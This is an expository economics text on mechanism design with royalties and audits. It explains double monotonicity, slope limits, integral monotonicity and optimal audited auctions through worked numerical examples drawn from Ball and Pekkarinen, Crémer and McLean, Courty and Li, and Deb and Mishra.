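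DeMarzo and colleagues concede that whether anyone can distort income this way depends on the context, and write, "We do not further defend this assumption here." They add that nearly all securities used in practice satisfy the condition and that it makes the auctions well behaved. Without it, the bidder with the best prospects might not win, or the seller might prefer a bid other than the highest. Avoiding these problems is a good reason for a theorist to adopt the condition, but it is not evidence that sellers have to obey it.

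### A stricter limit on the slope

A buyer who hides income can usually spend it on himself instead of burning it, for example by putting private expenses through the business. Suppose he can enjoy a fraction 1 − φ of each dollar he diverts. If he leaves the dollar in the accounts, he keeps 1 − s, where s is the payment slope. He has no reason to divert it as long as s does not exceed φ.

Ball and Pekkarinen call the resulting condition *generalised double monotonicity*. In their model, the payment that depends directly on true income is the penalty p that the seller charges after an audit. For given reports by the buyer, and for any two incomes π and π̂ with π̂ the higher, they require

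0 ≤ p(π̂) − p(π) ≤ φ(π̂ − π).

The slope limit φ is a fixed number between 0 and 1. At φ = 1 the condition is ordinary double monotonicity, which suits a buyer who can hide money but gains nothing from it. At φ = 0 the payment cannot depend on true income, so the seller can only use cash payments. If φ is 0.5, the half share and the capped royalty in the table satisfy the condition, but debt and the call option fail because each has a range where the slope is 1. When there are several bidders, each can have his own φ, with a lower limit for a bidder whose income is easier to manipulate.

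The limit can also be interpreted without diversion. Suppose an audit succeeds with probability φ and otherwise reveals nothing. If the penalty after a successful audit satisfies ordinary double monotonicity, the expected penalty has a slope between 0 and φ. Ball and Pekkarinen point to a precedent in Allingham and Sandmo's 1972 work on tax evasion, which assumed that evaders pay a fixed penalty rate on each undeclared dollar. Ball and Pekkarinen fix only the highest rate and let the rate vary below it.

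The slope limit determines how much of the buyer's rent a royalty can remove. Take any contract and let s(π) be its payment slope at income π. The high type, H, expects to pay more under it than the low type, L, by

∫ s(π)[G(π|L) − G(π|H)] dπ.

The term in square brackets is how much more likely the high type is than the low type to earn more than π. It is never negative, and the area under it equals the gap between the two types' expected incomes, θ_H − θ_L. If the slope never exceeds φ, the high type therefore expects to pay at most φ(θ_H − θ_L) more than the low type. Since the high type expects to earn θ_H − θ_L more, he gains at least (1 − φ)(θ_H − θ_L) more from the low type's contract than the low type does.

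In the example at the start of this section, the term in brackets is 0.2 at every income from zero to 10 million, and the gap between the types is 2 million. With φ = 0.5, the seller can remove at most 1 million of the high type's rent, the amount the 50% royalty removed earlier. The side bet removed all 2 million with a slope of 0.67 on the first 5 million of income and 1.33 on the rest.

The formula also helps explain Ball and Pekkarinen's remark that the upper limit on the slope is critical to their result and the lower limit is not. The same mechanism would remain optimal if they let the penalty fall with income at any fixed rate. A stretch with a negative slope lowers what the high type pays relative to the low type, which is the opposite of what the seller wants. The lower limit is also the half of double monotonicity with the weaker justification. In Innes's model, however, letting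 the payment fall with income changes the best contract completely.

### A slope of 1 can take everything

Ordinary double monotonicity still allows a slope of exactly 1, its upper limit, and the formula shows that this slope is enough to remove the whole rent. Ball and Pekkarinen illustrate this with an auction. Suppose everyone can see the asset's income and the seller can make the payment depend on it in any way. She holds a first-price auction, in which the highest bidder wins and pays his bid. Once the income is known, she charges the winner the difference between the income and his bid, or refunds him if the difference is negative.

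Suppose one bidder expects to earn 8 million from an asset and another expects to earn 6 million, and both bid what they expect. The first wins and pays 8 million. If the asset earns 11 million, he pays 3 million more, and if it earns 5 million, he gets 3 million back. Either way, his total payment equals the income, so he makes no profit. The seller receives 8 million on average, and the asset goes to the bidder who can earn the most from it.

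This payment satisfies double monotonicity because it rises dollar for dollar with income, and the amount the winner keeps is always zero and so never falls. Ordinary double monotonicity therefore does not protect the buyer's rent.

Bidders neither gain nor lose from any bid, so truthful bidding is an equilibrium, but so is every other way of bidding. The seller can give them a reason to be truthful at little cost by taking 99% of the income and auctioning the remaining 1% for cash in a second-price auction. The winner pays the runner-up's bid, so each bidder does best to bid what that 1% is worth to him. In the example, the winner would pay 60,000 dollars for a share worth 80,000, keeping 20,000 dollars, compared with 2 million if the seller had auctioned the whole asset this way.

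Protecting the buyer requires a further obstacle, such as a slope limit below 1. Under that limit, the seller can recover only the fraction φ of the rent, even if audits are free.

Another reason to impose it is the cost of audits. In Ball and Pekkarinen's main model, the seller must audit the winner every time to take everything. If she could set penalties of any size, she could audit one winner in a hundred and multiply the penalty by a hundred. The expected payment would be the same, and the cost of audits would fall by 99%. But the penalty would then rise by 100 dollars for each extra dollar of income, which the slope limit rules out.

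A seller's need for cash can protect the buyer too. DeMarzo and colleagues describe a project that requires a 1 million dollar investment. Alice expects it to bring in 4 million and Bob expects 3 million. In a second-price cash auction, Bob bids 2 million, so Alice wins at that price and keeps a rent of 1 million. Jacques Crémer pointed out in 1987 that a seller with cash of her own can do better by paying for the investment herself, giving the project to Alice and keeping all the revenue, which leaves her with the full 3 million of surplus. A seller who is short of cash can't do this. She may even be selling the project to raise the 1 million.

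The scheme can also fail when the seller has plenty of cash. Suppose the seller leaves Alice a 10% stake, auctions it for cash and reimburses 90% of the investment. Alice's stake is worth 300,000 dollars after her share of the cost, and she pays Bob's bid of 200,000 for it. If Alice invests, she makes 100,000. If she keeps the 900,000 reimbursement and invests nothing, she makes 700,000. DeMarzo and colleagues think this kind of temptation is probably why Crémer's scheme isn't seen in practice. They cite US government auctions of oil leases in which bidders offered very high royalty rates and then left the fields undeveloped, so the government collected almost nothing. Those royalties were less than 100% of revenue, which suggests that the practical limit on the slope is well below 1 in some industries.

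Figueroa and Inostroza's seller also needs cash, but for a different reason. She values a dollar of future income at less than a dollar today, while the investor values both equally. She could avoid paying rents by keeping all the income, but then she would raise no money. To raise money, she has to sell the investor a claim on the income, and he earns a rent from his private information about that claim.

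### Betting on rivals instead of income

Crémer and McLean (1988), in *Full Extraction of the Surplus in Bayesian and Dominant Strategy Auctions*, generalized Myerson's example of an auction with two bidders whose valuations are correlated. They worked out exactly when a seller can use what bidders know about each other to earn as much as if she knew every bidder's valuation. As in Myerson's example, each report carries a side bet, or lottery, on what the rivals report. Roughly, suitable lotteries exist if no type's beliefs about his rivals are a weighted average of other types' beliefs.

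The lotteries can be very large. Myerson's bidder had to risk losing 30 on an object worth 10 to him. If we lower the chance that the two bidders' values match from two-thirds to 51%, the two types hold almost the same beliefs, and the seller needs a much larger bet to tell them apart, with the bidder risking about 560. *Extraction of the surplus in standard auctions* (2003) credits Robert with showing that full extraction fails if bidders have limited liability or dislike risk, and adds that it also fails if payments can depend only on the bids.

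A payment with a slope of 1 in income requires no such bets. In Ball and Pekkarinen's benchmark, the winner never pays more in total than the asset has earned, however little the income reveals about his type. Crémer and McLean's lotteries also require the bidders' types to be correlated with one another. Ball and Pekkarinen assume that types are independent, which rules out the lotteries, and a single buyer has no rivals to bet on. A royalty instead uses the correlation between a buyer's income and his own type, which is always present.

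The side bet at the start of this section applies Crémer and McLean's method to that correlation, and double monotonicity forbids such bets. Figueroa and Inostroza give this as part of the reason their seller cannot take the whole surplus even though income and type are correlated. The other part is her need for cash, since the investor has to pay before anyone knows the income. They add that limited liability would generally block the lotteries used in Crémer and McLean's method even without the monotonicity condition.

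### A condition on income, not on type

Double monotonicity applies to each contract separately. It restricts how a buyer's payment varies with income, but not how the contracts for different types relate to each other. A menu can therefore consist entirely of double monotone contracts and still fail to make buyers truthful, as the earlier menu does with its flat fee for the low type and 50% royalty for the high type.

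A menu can also induce truthful reporting without satisfying double monotonicity. With the side-bet menu, for example, each type is willing to choose the contract meant for him as long as nobody can tamper with the income. Truthful reporting requires a separate condition on how the allocation and the payment slopes change from one type to the next.

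## Which income-contingent menus make truthful reporting optimal?

Buyers will report truthfully, at suitable up-front prices, if a higher type always has at least as large a stake in each dollar the asset might earn. A buyer's stake in a dollar is his allocation times the share of that dollar he keeps, or q(1 − s). With cash payments he keeps the whole dollar, so the condition becomes the earlier rule that the allocation must not fall as the type rises. With royalties, a higher type can receive a smaller allocation if he keeps a large enough share of the income, and a larger allocation can violate the condition if he keeps too small a share.

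Suppose for now that everyone can see the income at no cost, so the seller needs no audits. A buyer who reports r gets allocation q(r), pays an up-front price t(r), and owes a further payment that rises with income at slope s(r, π). The up-front price includes anything he would owe at zero income.

### How fast rents rise

A buyer of type θ earns more than π with probability 1 − G(π|θ), so that is his chance of earning the next dollar after π. He keeps a share 1 − s of it. Adding up all the dollars he might earn, type θ expects the following profit if he reports r:

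V(r, θ) = q(r) ∫ (1 − s(r, π))(1 − G(π|θ)) dπ − t(r).

His true type matters only through G. A slightly higher type with the same contract therefore gains at the rate

R(r, θ) = q(r) ∫ (1 − s(r, π))(−∂G(π|θ)/∂θ) dπ.

This is the contract's *rent slope* for type θ. By the envelope formula, the rent of a truthful buyer rises at the rent slope of his own contract:

U′(θ) = R(θ, θ) = q(θ) ∫ (1 − s(θ, π))(−∂G(π|θ)/∂θ) dπ.

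The term −∂G/∂θ measures how much a small increase in type raises the chance of earning more than π. Because θ is the buyer's expected income, these terms integrate to 1 over all incomes. The integral is therefore a weighted average of the retained slopes, with the most weight on the income levels where the type most affects the chance of earning more. With cash payments the average is 1, so the rent rises at rate q, as before, and a 50% royalty halves that rate.

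Suppose types run from 4 to 6 million dollars for the asset that earns nothing, 5 million or 10 million. Each extra million of θ moves 10 percentage points of probability from earning nothing to earning 10 million, so every dollar of earnings up to 10 million has the same weight in the buyer's average retained slope. If the seller takes the first 4 million as debt, that average is 0.6, and the buyer's rent rises by 60 cents for each extra dollar he expects to earn. If she instead takes everything above 4 million, his rent rises by 40 cents.

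The weights can also be concentrated. Suppose a buyer's income is equally likely to be anything within 1 million dollars of his type. No type then earns less than 3 million, so every type pays a debt of 3 million in full. The debt works exactly like a cash price and removes no rent.

When payments are in cash, the allocation determines the rents up to a constant, but with royalties the rents also depend on the payment slopes. Two menus with the same allocation can therefore earn the seller different amounts. Ball and Pekkarinen identify this as the main difficulty in adapting Myerson's method, and they resolve it by using the slope limit to find the smallest rent the seller could leave each type.

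### What double monotonicity contributes

Double monotonicity keeps every retained slope between 0 and 1, so a contract's rent slope is between 0 and q. With this common bound and some smoothness in how G varies with the type, Milgrom and Segal's version of the envelope formula applies. If the seller could offer side bets of any size, the menu might contain ever steeper contracts, with no common bound on their slopes. Kinks in the payment, such as the one at a royalty cap, do not invalidate the formula because each affects the slope at only one income.

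Double monotonicity also ensures that rents never fall as the type rises. Higher types are more likely to earn above any given income, and no buyer loses by earning more, so a higher type does at least as well from any contract as a lower type. The seller therefore only needs to check that the lowest type is willing to take part, and she sets that type's rent to zero.

Without the upper limit on the payment slope, this can fail. Suppose the seller doubles the stakes of the earlier side bet, which came with an up-front price of 4 million. The low type still expects to break even on the bet, but the high type now expects to lose 4 million on it instead of 2 million. After paying the up-front price, he expects to lose 2 million overall, even though his asset is worth more than the low type's. If the seller offered no other contract, only the low type would buy.

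### The exact condition

The envelope formula ensures only that a buyer has nothing to gain, to first order, from a very small lie. To check larger lies, compare two payoffs as the true type moves from r to θ. The rent of truthful buyers changes at the rate R(x, x) as the type x passes through the range. The payoff from always taking the contract meant for r changes at the rate R(r, x). Both payoffs start at U(r), so type θ gains from telling the truth rather than reporting r by

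U(θ) − V(r, θ) = ∫ [R(x, x) − R(r, x)] dx, with the integral running from r to θ.

Truthful reporting is optimal if and only if rents follow the envelope formula and this integral is non-negative for every pair of types. The up-front prices do not appear in the integral, so the seller can test an allocation and its royalties first. If they pass, she sets each up-front price to the income the buyer expects to keep minus his rent.

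Pavan, Segal and Toikka (2014), in *Dynamic Mechanism Design*, call the condition *integral monotonicity* and trace its static version to Rochet (1987). Their proof is short because the gain from truthful reporting is zero when θ = r, and the integral adds up how that gain changes from there.

A menu with a continuum of royalty rates shows the condition at work. Types again run from 4 to 6 million dollars, and every buyer gets the asset. The royalty rate is (6 − θ)/4, so it falls from 50% for the lowest type to zero for the highest. The rent slope is (θ − 2)/4, and the resulting up-front price is θ²/8. A buyer of type 5 can compare his own contract with the two at the ends of the menu:

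| Contract chosen by type 5 | Royalty | Up-front price (millions) | Expected profit (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meant for type 4 | 50% | 2 | 0.5 |
| His own | 25% | 3.125 | 0.625 |
| Meant for type 6 | None | 4.5 | 0.5 |

Either lie costs him 125,000 dollars, which matches the integral. The highest type keeps a rent of 1.5 million dollars, compared with 2 million if the seller sold to everyone at a flat price of 4 million.

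### Checking one dollar at a time

The integral condition is awkward to use because it covers every pair of types and depends on the distribution of income. A simpler test comes from writing out the difference between the two rent slopes:

R(x, x) − R(r, x) = ∫ [q(x)(1 − s(x, π)) − q(r)(1 − s(r, π))](−∂G(π|x)/∂x) dπ.

The square brackets compare the stakes of types x and r in the dollar earned at income π. Suppose that, at every income, the stake q(1 − s) never falls as the type rises (the *retained-slope condition*). If a buyer understates his type by reporting r, the integral covers only types x above r, so the brackets are never negative. The weights outside them are never negative either, because higher types are more likely to exceed any given income. The integral is therefore non-negative, and he gains nothing by understating his type. He gains nothing by overstating it either, for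 the same reason as with cash.

The seller can apply this test without knowing the distribution of income, as long as higher types have better income prospects in the sense of first-order stochastic dominance. She needs the distribution only to set the up-front prices. A menu passes if the allocation never falls with the type and the payment slope never rises with it. Ball and Pekkarinen use this to show that their best menu is truthful, since higher types are at least as likely to get the asset, and they stop paying royalties at lower incomes.

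A menu can fail the test and still make truthful reporting optimal. The exact condition averages over incomes, so a higher type's larger stake in some dollars can offset a smaller stake in others.

### Linear royalties

The test becomes exact when each contract takes a fixed percentage of income. Type θ's expected profit from reporting r is then

V(r, θ) = q(r)(1 − s(r))θ − t(r).

This is the cash problem with the stake q(1 − s) in place of the quantity. By the same proof, an allocation and its royalty rates are implementable if and only if the stake never falls as the type rises. The income distribution now matters only through its mean, because each buyer cares only about his expected income.

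Four menus show what the rule allows. The low type expects to earn $4 million from the asset and the high type $6 million. The last two columns give the most, in millions of dollars, that each type would pay up front to switch from the low type's contract to the high type's. A negative number means that type would need a discount of that size to switch.

| Low type's contract | High type's contract | Low stake | High stake | Low type would pay | High type would pay |
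|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| q = 1, royalty 50% | q = 1, no royalty | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| q = 1, no royalty | q = 1, royalty 50% | 1 | 0.5 | −2 | −3 |
| q = 1, royalty 50% | q = 0.8, royalty 20% | 0.5 | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.84 |
| q = 0.5, no royalty | q = 1, royalty 60% | 0.5 | 0.4 | −0.4 | −0.6 |

The seller can separate the types only if the high type would pay at least as much as the low type to switch. The first and third menus are therefore implementable, and the others are not. The first two menus are the earlier ones that combined a flat fee with a 50% royalty.

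In the third menu, the high type has only an 80% chance of getting the asset, while the low type gets it for certain. This would be impossible with cash payments. The high type accepts the lower chance because he keeps 80 cents of each dollar instead of 50. If the low type pays 2 million up front, the seller can charge the high type up to 2.84 million without either type wanting to switch.

But the seller would rarely want this menu. She could give the high type the asset for certain with a 36% royalty, which leaves his stake at 0.64. If the up-front prices stayed the same, each buyer would make the same choice and expect the same profit, while the seller would expect to collect $1.2 million more from the high type because the asset would never go unused. She would prefer the original contract only if providing the asset or collecting the larger royalty cost her more than that.

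The fourth menu fails even though the high type gets more of the asset. He keeps only 40 cents of each dollar, so he would need a discount of at least $600,000 to choose the contract meant for him, but the low type would take that contract for any discount above $400,000. To give the high type the asset for certain, the seller must cap the high type's royalty at 50%.

The same rule applies when the money flows the other way, as in *The Screening Cost of Liquidity* (Sun, 2026), where a firm pays a supplier partly in advance and partly through a bonus tied to measured performance. The advance is worth the same to every type, so only the bonus can separate them, and truthful reporting requires a bonus rate that never falls as the type rises. Sun shows that the firm should let the supplier borrow part of what he needs, even though the firm can borrow more cheaply, because a larger advance would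 leave less room for the bonus.

### Refunds and other delayed information

In Courty and Li's model, travellers buy tickets before they know how much they will value the trip. Let y(r, v) be the probability that a traveller flies if he bought contract r and his valuation turns out to be v. His rent slope is the same integral as before, with y in place of the stake q(1 − s), because he benefits from an extra dollar of valuation only if he flies, just as a buyer benefits from an extra dollar of income only to the extent that he keeps it.

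One of Courty and Li's examples has two kinds of traveller. Leisure travellers value a seat at 600 dollars. Business travellers have an even chance of needing to travel, and value a seat at 1,000 dollars if they do and at nothing if they don't. The airline offers a non-refundable ticket for 600 dollars and a fully refundable one for 1,000. Business travellers would lose 100 dollars on average with the cheaper ticket, so they buy the refundable one, and leisure travellers are willing to buy the other. The airline collects an average of 500 dollars from each business traveller, compared with 300 if it had waited until everyone knew their plans and charged 600 dollars.

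Courty and Li show that when higher types are more likely to value the seat above any given amount, a rule is implementable if higher types fly at least as often at each valuation. Higher types must then have smaller refunds, since a traveller flies whenever he values the seat at more than the refund. The rule must also let a traveller fly at least as often when his valuation is higher, because otherwise he would misreport the valuation once he learned it. A royalty contract doesn't need this second condition when everyone can see the income, so the buyer's stake can fall as income rises, as it does when the seller takes everything above 4 million dollars.

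Business travellers' valuations in the example are more spread out, so they are more likely to exceed a high threshold but less likely to exceed a low one. Courty and Li also cover this case, for types whose distributions all cross at a single valuation. A rule is implementable if everyone flies at valuations above the crossing point and types with more spread-out valuations fly less often at valuations below it. A smaller chance of flying below that point raises the rent slope because its weights there are negative.

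Pavan and colleagues extend the analysis to buyers who receive information over many periods. They explain why the integral condition does not reduce to a simple rule about the allocation, although it does with cash. In their model, one report can affect what a buyer gets in every later period. Similarly, a royalty buyer's report determines his allocation and the share he keeps at every income, and these can move in opposite directions.

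They therefore offer several simpler tests that are sufficient but not necessary. The strictest requires a higher report to increase the buyer's allocation in every period. A looser one, called *average monotonicity*, requires only that a higher report increase the rent slope, which averages over periods and later information. For royalties, this means that R(r, θ) must never fall as r rises, whereas the retained-slope condition applies to each dollar separately. In Pavan and colleagues' auction for goods whose value buyers learn by using them, the best allocation fails the strictest test but satisfies average monotonicity. *A Theory of Dynamic Mechanism Design with Endogenous Information and Hidden Actions* (2026) adapts these tests to buyers who also take actions that the seller cannot see.

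Researchers often ignore the integral condition while looking for the best menu and check it afterwards. Yang (2026) points out in *Screening Frontiers* that this makes it hard to find menus that pool many types. His own method handles large lies directly. He uses it to show that an airline should sell everyone the same non-refundable ticket if higher types expect to value the trip more and are also proportionally more uncertain about its value.

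### Which allocations can royalties support?

So far the royalties have been given. If the seller can choose them, she can implement many allocations that she could not implement with cash. Suppose the slope limit is φ, so a buyer always keeps at least a share 1 − φ of each extra dollar, and compare a type θ with a lower type r. To stop the higher type from taking the lower type's contract, his rent must exceed the lower type's by at least (1 − φ)q(r)(θ − r). To stop the lower type from taking the higher type's contract, the difference can be at most q(θ)(θ − r). Both are possible only if

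q(θ) ≥ (1 − φ)q(r).

Linear royalties can implement every allocation that satisfies this inequality. The seller finds the largest allocation given to any type up to θ, and sets type θ's stake to 1 − φ times that allocation. The stake never falls as the type rises, and the inequality ensures that some royalty rate between 0 and φ produces it. At φ = 0, the inequality reduces to the cash rule. At φ = 0.5, a higher type can get as little as half of what a lower type gets. At φ = 1, any allocation is possible, because the seller can take all the income and leave buyers indifferent between contracts.

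*Implementation with Contingent Contracts* (Deb and Mishra, 2014) proves a more general result about linear contracts. It lets the seller choose among any set of options, so one type might earn more than another from some options and less from others. It also allows nonlinear contracts of any shape, as long as a buyer always keeps more when he earns more. This condition excludes contracts that give the seller every extra dollar over some range, such as call options, so that the seller cannot solve the problem by making buyers indifferent.

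They illustrate the power of royalties with two people and two options. A planner wants the option that is better for whichever person does worse. The second person gets 4 from option A and 2 from option B, and everyone knows this. The first person may be either of two types:

| First person's type | Gets from A | Gets from B | Planner's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 3 | 5 | A |
| Weak | 1 | 2 | B |

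With up-front payments alone, the planner would have to charge at least 2 more for option B to stop the strong type from claiming to be weak, but the weak type would pay only 1 more for it. If the planner instead takes half of the earnings of anyone who reports being weak, it needs no up-front payments. The strong type keeps 3 by telling the truth and 2.5 by lying, while the weak type keeps 1 either way.

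Whether truthful reporting can be optimal depends on *acyclicity*. If one type would earn at least as much from a second type's option as the second type does, he must end up with at least as much as the second type, because he can take that type's contract. Now consider a chain of types in which each would earn at least as much from the next type's option as the next type does. What they end up with can't rise along the chain. But if the last type would earn strictly more from the first type's option than the first type does, he must end up with strictly more than the first type, which is a contradiction. Acyclicity rules out such loops.

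Suppose one company would earn 3 million dollars in the north and 5 million in the south, while another would earn 5 million in the north and 3 million in the south. No contract of the kind Deb and Mishra allow can send each company to the region where it earns less. Each company could earn 5 million in the region where the other earns 3 million, so for both to report truthfully, each would have to end up with strictly more than the other, which is impossible.

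If the number of types is finite and there are no such loops, linear contracts are enough. The proof arranges the types in tiers, so that a type in a lower tier always earns less from a higher type's option than the higher type does. It then lets higher tiers keep larger shares. A high type may earn much more from a low type's option than the low type does, but he gains little by taking it if he keeps only a small share. In the planner's example, let λ be the share the strong type keeps and μ the share the weak type keeps. Up-front payments that make both honest exist if and only if

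λ(3 − 1) + μ(2 − 5) ≥ 0.

The first bracket is how much more the strong type earns from option A than the weak type would. The second is how much less the weak type earns from option B than the strong type would. With cash, both shares are 1 and the condition fails. It holds once the weak type's share is at most two thirds of the strong type's. More types add more such conditions, some involving longer chains, but the proof shows that choosing the shares one tier at a time can satisfy them all.

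The original method of building the tiers contained a mistake, which Deb and Mishra (2016) corrected in *Corrigendum to “Implementation with Contingent Contracts”* without changing any of the results. The theorem needs a finite number of types. Deb and Mishra found a counterexample with infinitely many, although linear contracts are still sufficient if the problem is smooth enough.

Linear contracts can match the allocation of a nonlinear menu, but they cannot always match its payoffs. In another of Deb and Mishra's examples, a nonlinear menu gives three types payoffs of 20, 15 and 5. The middle type earns 20 from his option, while the top type would earn 30 from it and the bottom type 10. The middle type's contract must let a buyer keep at most half of the earnings between 20 and 30, or the top type would take it, and all of the earnings between 10 and 20, or the bottom type would. No single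 royalty rate does both, but a contract with no royalty on the first 20 and a 50% royalty above that does, and it satisfies double monotonicity. A seller who wants the most revenue may therefore need a nonlinear royalty even when a linear one would produce the same allocation.

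## What is the best mechanism when income must be audited?

If the seller can't see the winner's income unless she pays for an audit, her best mechanism charges him some cash up front, plus a royalty at the highest permitted rate, φ, up to a cap. She audits him only if he reports too little income to owe the full cap. Buyers with better prospects pay more cash and face lower caps. Ball and Pekkarinen proved this under two assumptions about the distributions of types and incomes.

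### The rules of the auction

The auction runs in the same order as a sale to one buyer, except that several bidders report their types and the seller gives the asset to at most one of them. She can charge an up-front payment that depends only on the bids, a royalty that also depends on the income the winner reports, and a penalty after an audit. An audit costs her c, and she announces in advance which reports she will audit.

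The slope limit φ applies to the penalty, so the seller cannot fine liars heavily. If a winner hides 1 million dollars and the seller catches him, he owes at most φ million dollars more than if his report had been true.

Which side pays for the audit doesn't matter, since the seller can adjust the up-front price to compensate. The seller also earns as much with an inaccurate audit as with a perfect one if the audit's estimate is right on average and tends to be higher when income is higher, because both sides care only about average payments.

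The seller must be able to commit to auditing. Everyone reports truthfully in equilibrium, so once a report arrives, she knows an audit would find nothing, and she would rather save the money. If the winner expected her to skip the audit, he would report zero income.

### Why the seller checks low reports

A royalty gives the winner a reason to report less than he earned, so the seller has to audit the reports that come with small payments. Townsend (1979), in *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification*, analyzed this problem for two people who agree to share one person's uncertain income. Unaudited reports must all carry the same payment, because otherwise the person earning the income would always choose the one with the smallest payment. Audited reports must carry a smaller payment than that, or he would make an unaudited report instead. If payments rise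 with income, the audited reports are therefore the low ones.

Suppose the seller audited only reports above 5 million dollars. A winner who earned 8 million could report 4 million, avoid the audit and pay what a winner who earned 4 million pays. The seller would spend money on audits without being able to charge high earners more than low earners.

The same reasoning limits how steep the payment can be. Compare two winners with the same bid, one of whom earns a dollar more than the other. The richer one can copy the poorer one's report. He then pays the same royalty, and if a is the probability that this report triggers an audit, his expected penalty is at most aφ higher. Truthful reporting can't cost him more than this lie would, so the payment slope at income π satisfies

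s(π) ≤ φa(π).

Without audits, the payment can't rise with income. To charge the full rate φ on the next dollar of income above π, the seller must audit every winner who reports π.

### What an audit is worth

A royalty reduces the rents of higher types, as it does when everyone can see the income. With audits, the buyer's rent rises at least as fast as

U′(θ) ≥ q(θ) [1 − φ ∫ a(θ, π)(−∂G(π|θ)/∂θ) dπ].

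This comes from the earlier formula for the rent slope, with the payment slope replaced by its upper limit, φa. The seller's profit is the income that the asset earns, minus the buyer's rent and the cost of audits. As with cash, each type's rent slope counts once for every type above him, which brings in the inverse hazard rate, h(θ). The most that serving type θ can be worth to the seller is therefore

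θ − h(θ) + φh(θ) ∫ a(θ, π)(−∂G(π|θ)/∂θ) dπ − c ∫ a(θ, π)g(π|θ) dπ,

where g is the density of income. The first two terms are Myerson's virtual value. The third is the rent that royalties recover, and the last is the expected cost of the audits that support them.

The seller can now decide separately for each income whether an audit is worthwhile. Define

μ(θ, π) = h(θ) × (−∂G(π|θ)/∂θ)/g(π|θ).

The fraction measures how much more a slightly higher type earns with the same luck. If the median income rises by 80 cents for each extra dollar of θ, for example, the fraction is 0.8 at the median. An audit at income π recovers φμ on average and costs c, so the seller audits if φμ is at least c. Her gain is proportional to the probability of an audit, so she has no reason to audit at random. The virtual value becomes

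ψ(θ) = θ − h(θ) + E[max{φμ(θ, π) − c, 0}],

where the average is over the incomes that type θ might earn. It is never below Myerson's virtual value, so with a single buyer the seller serves at least as many types as she would with cash.

If audits are free, the seller always audits, and the virtual value is θ − (1 − φ)h(θ). The winner then pays a royalty at rate φ with no cap. If audits cost more than they could ever recover, the virtual value is Myerson's and the seller uses only cash payments. If audits cost anything, she never audits the highest type, because there is no higher type who could copy his contract.

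### One buyer and two contracts

Suppose there is one buyer, whose type is equally likely to be anything from 1 million to 3 million dollars. His income is his type plus luck, which is equally likely to be anything from -1 million to 1 million dollars. The slope limit is 1/2, and an audit costs 250,000 dollars.

Here h(θ) is 3 − θ. An extra dollar of θ raises income by a dollar whatever the buyer's luck, so μ is also 3 − θ at every income. An audit recovers (3 − θ)/2 and costs 1/4, so it is worthwhile for types below 2.5, however much they earn. In millions of dollars, the virtual value is

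- 1.5θ − 1.75 for types below 2.5, and
- 2θ − 3 for types above 2.5.

It reaches zero at θ = 7/6, or about 1.167 million. With cash alone it would reach zero at 1.5 million, which would also be the best price. The seller can implement her best mechanism with a menu of two contracts:

| Contract | Up-front price (millions) | Royalty | Audit | Buyers who choose it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Royalty | 0.583 | 50%, no cap | Always | Types from 1.167 to 2.5 |
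| Flat fee | 1.833 | None | Never | Types above 2.5 |

Type θ expects to pay 0.583 + θ/2 under the royalty contract. This payment equals the flat fee at θ = 2.5, so lower types prefer the royalty and higher types prefer the fee. The lowest type served expects to pay everything he earns.

Two thirds of buyers choose the royalty contract. They pay 1.5 million on average, of which the seller keeps 1.25 million after the audit. A quarter of buyers pay the flat fee, and the remaining twelfth don't buy. The seller's average profit is 1.292 million, about 15% more than the 1.125 million she would earn with the best cash price. The asset would earn 2 million on average if every type received it, and the table breaks down this amount.

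| Millions of dollars, on average | Best cash price | Best menu |
|---|---|---|
| Seller's profit | 1.125 | 1.292 |
| Buyer's rent | 0.563 | 0.451 |
| Audits | 0 | 0.167 |
| Income lost when the asset goes unsold | 0.313 | 0.090 |

Buyers keep less rent in total than they would with the cash price, but those with types between 1.167 and 1.833 do better. Some of them would not have bought at 1.5 million, and the others pay less on average under the royalty contract. Buyers with types above 1.833 do worse.

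The flat fee adds little to the profit. The seller would earn 1.260 million if she offered only the royalty contract. Adding the fee lets her stop auditing the top quarter of buyers. They have few types above them, so royalties on their income would recover less in rent than the audits would cost.

Ball and Pekkarinen show that a seller facing a single buyer needs at most two contracts if income is the buyer's type plus independent luck and their two assumptions hold. An audit is then equally useful at every income, so the seller taxes either all of the buyer's income or none of it.

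### Where royalty caps come from

A cap makes sense if audits recover less rent at high incomes than at low ones. In Ball and Pekkarinen's example, the buyer sees a signal γ, which is equally likely to be anything from 1 to 2. His income in millions of dollars is the square root of γ plus luck, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Because of the square root, a better signal adds less to an income that is already high. The slope limit is 1, so the seller can take every dollar up to the cap, and an audit costs $400,000.

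An audit recovers (2 − γ)/(2π), which falls as income rises, so auditing is worthwhile only for incomes up to (2 − γ)/0.8 million. With a single buyer, the payment formulas give the following contracts, in thousands of dollars.

| Buyer's expected income | Up-front price | Royalty cap | Chance of an audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,227 | 49 | 1,225 | 48% |
| 1,260 | 116 | 1,125 | 17% |
| 1,277 or more | 1,237 | No royalty | 0% |

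The buyer in the second row pays 67,000 dollars more up front than the buyer in the first, in return for a cap that is 100,000 lower. The second contract is cheaper if the buyer's asset earns more than about 1.19 million, and the first is cheaper if it earns less. Higher types' assets are more likely to earn more than that, so these buyers are willing to pay for the lower cap.

If the first buyer's asset earns only 1.1 million, he hands over all of it as a royalty and doesn't recover his 49,000 dollars.

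### The general result

With several bidders, the seller works out each bidder's virtual value from his own type distribution, income distribution, audit cost and slope limit. She gives the asset to the bidder with the highest virtual value, or keeps it if all the virtual values are negative. Let π*(θ) be the highest income at which she wants to audit a winner of type θ. A winner who reports income π′ then pays a royalty of

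φ × min{π′, π*(θ)}.

She audits him if π′ is below π*(θ). If he earned more than he reported, he pays the royalty he still owes, and if he earned less, she refunds the difference. As before, the up-front price is the income he expects to keep minus his rent. With a single buyer, that rent is

∫ q(x)(1 − Φ(x)) dx, with the integral running from the lowest type to θ.

Here Φ(x) is the fraction by which royalties reduce the rent slope of type x. It ranges from zero, if the bidder pays no royalty, to φ, if all his income is subject to royalties. With several bidders, the same formula applies for any given rival bids. Losing bidders pay nothing, and the seller never collects a penalty in equilibrium.

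The seller audits a buyer less when he claims better prospects. Audits make royalties collectable, and the seller uses royalties to stop higher types from choosing contracts meant for lower ones. When the winner's own type is high, there are fewer higher types to deter. A low income is more surprising from a buyer who claimed excellent prospects, but this is no reason to audit him more, because nobody lies in equilibrium.

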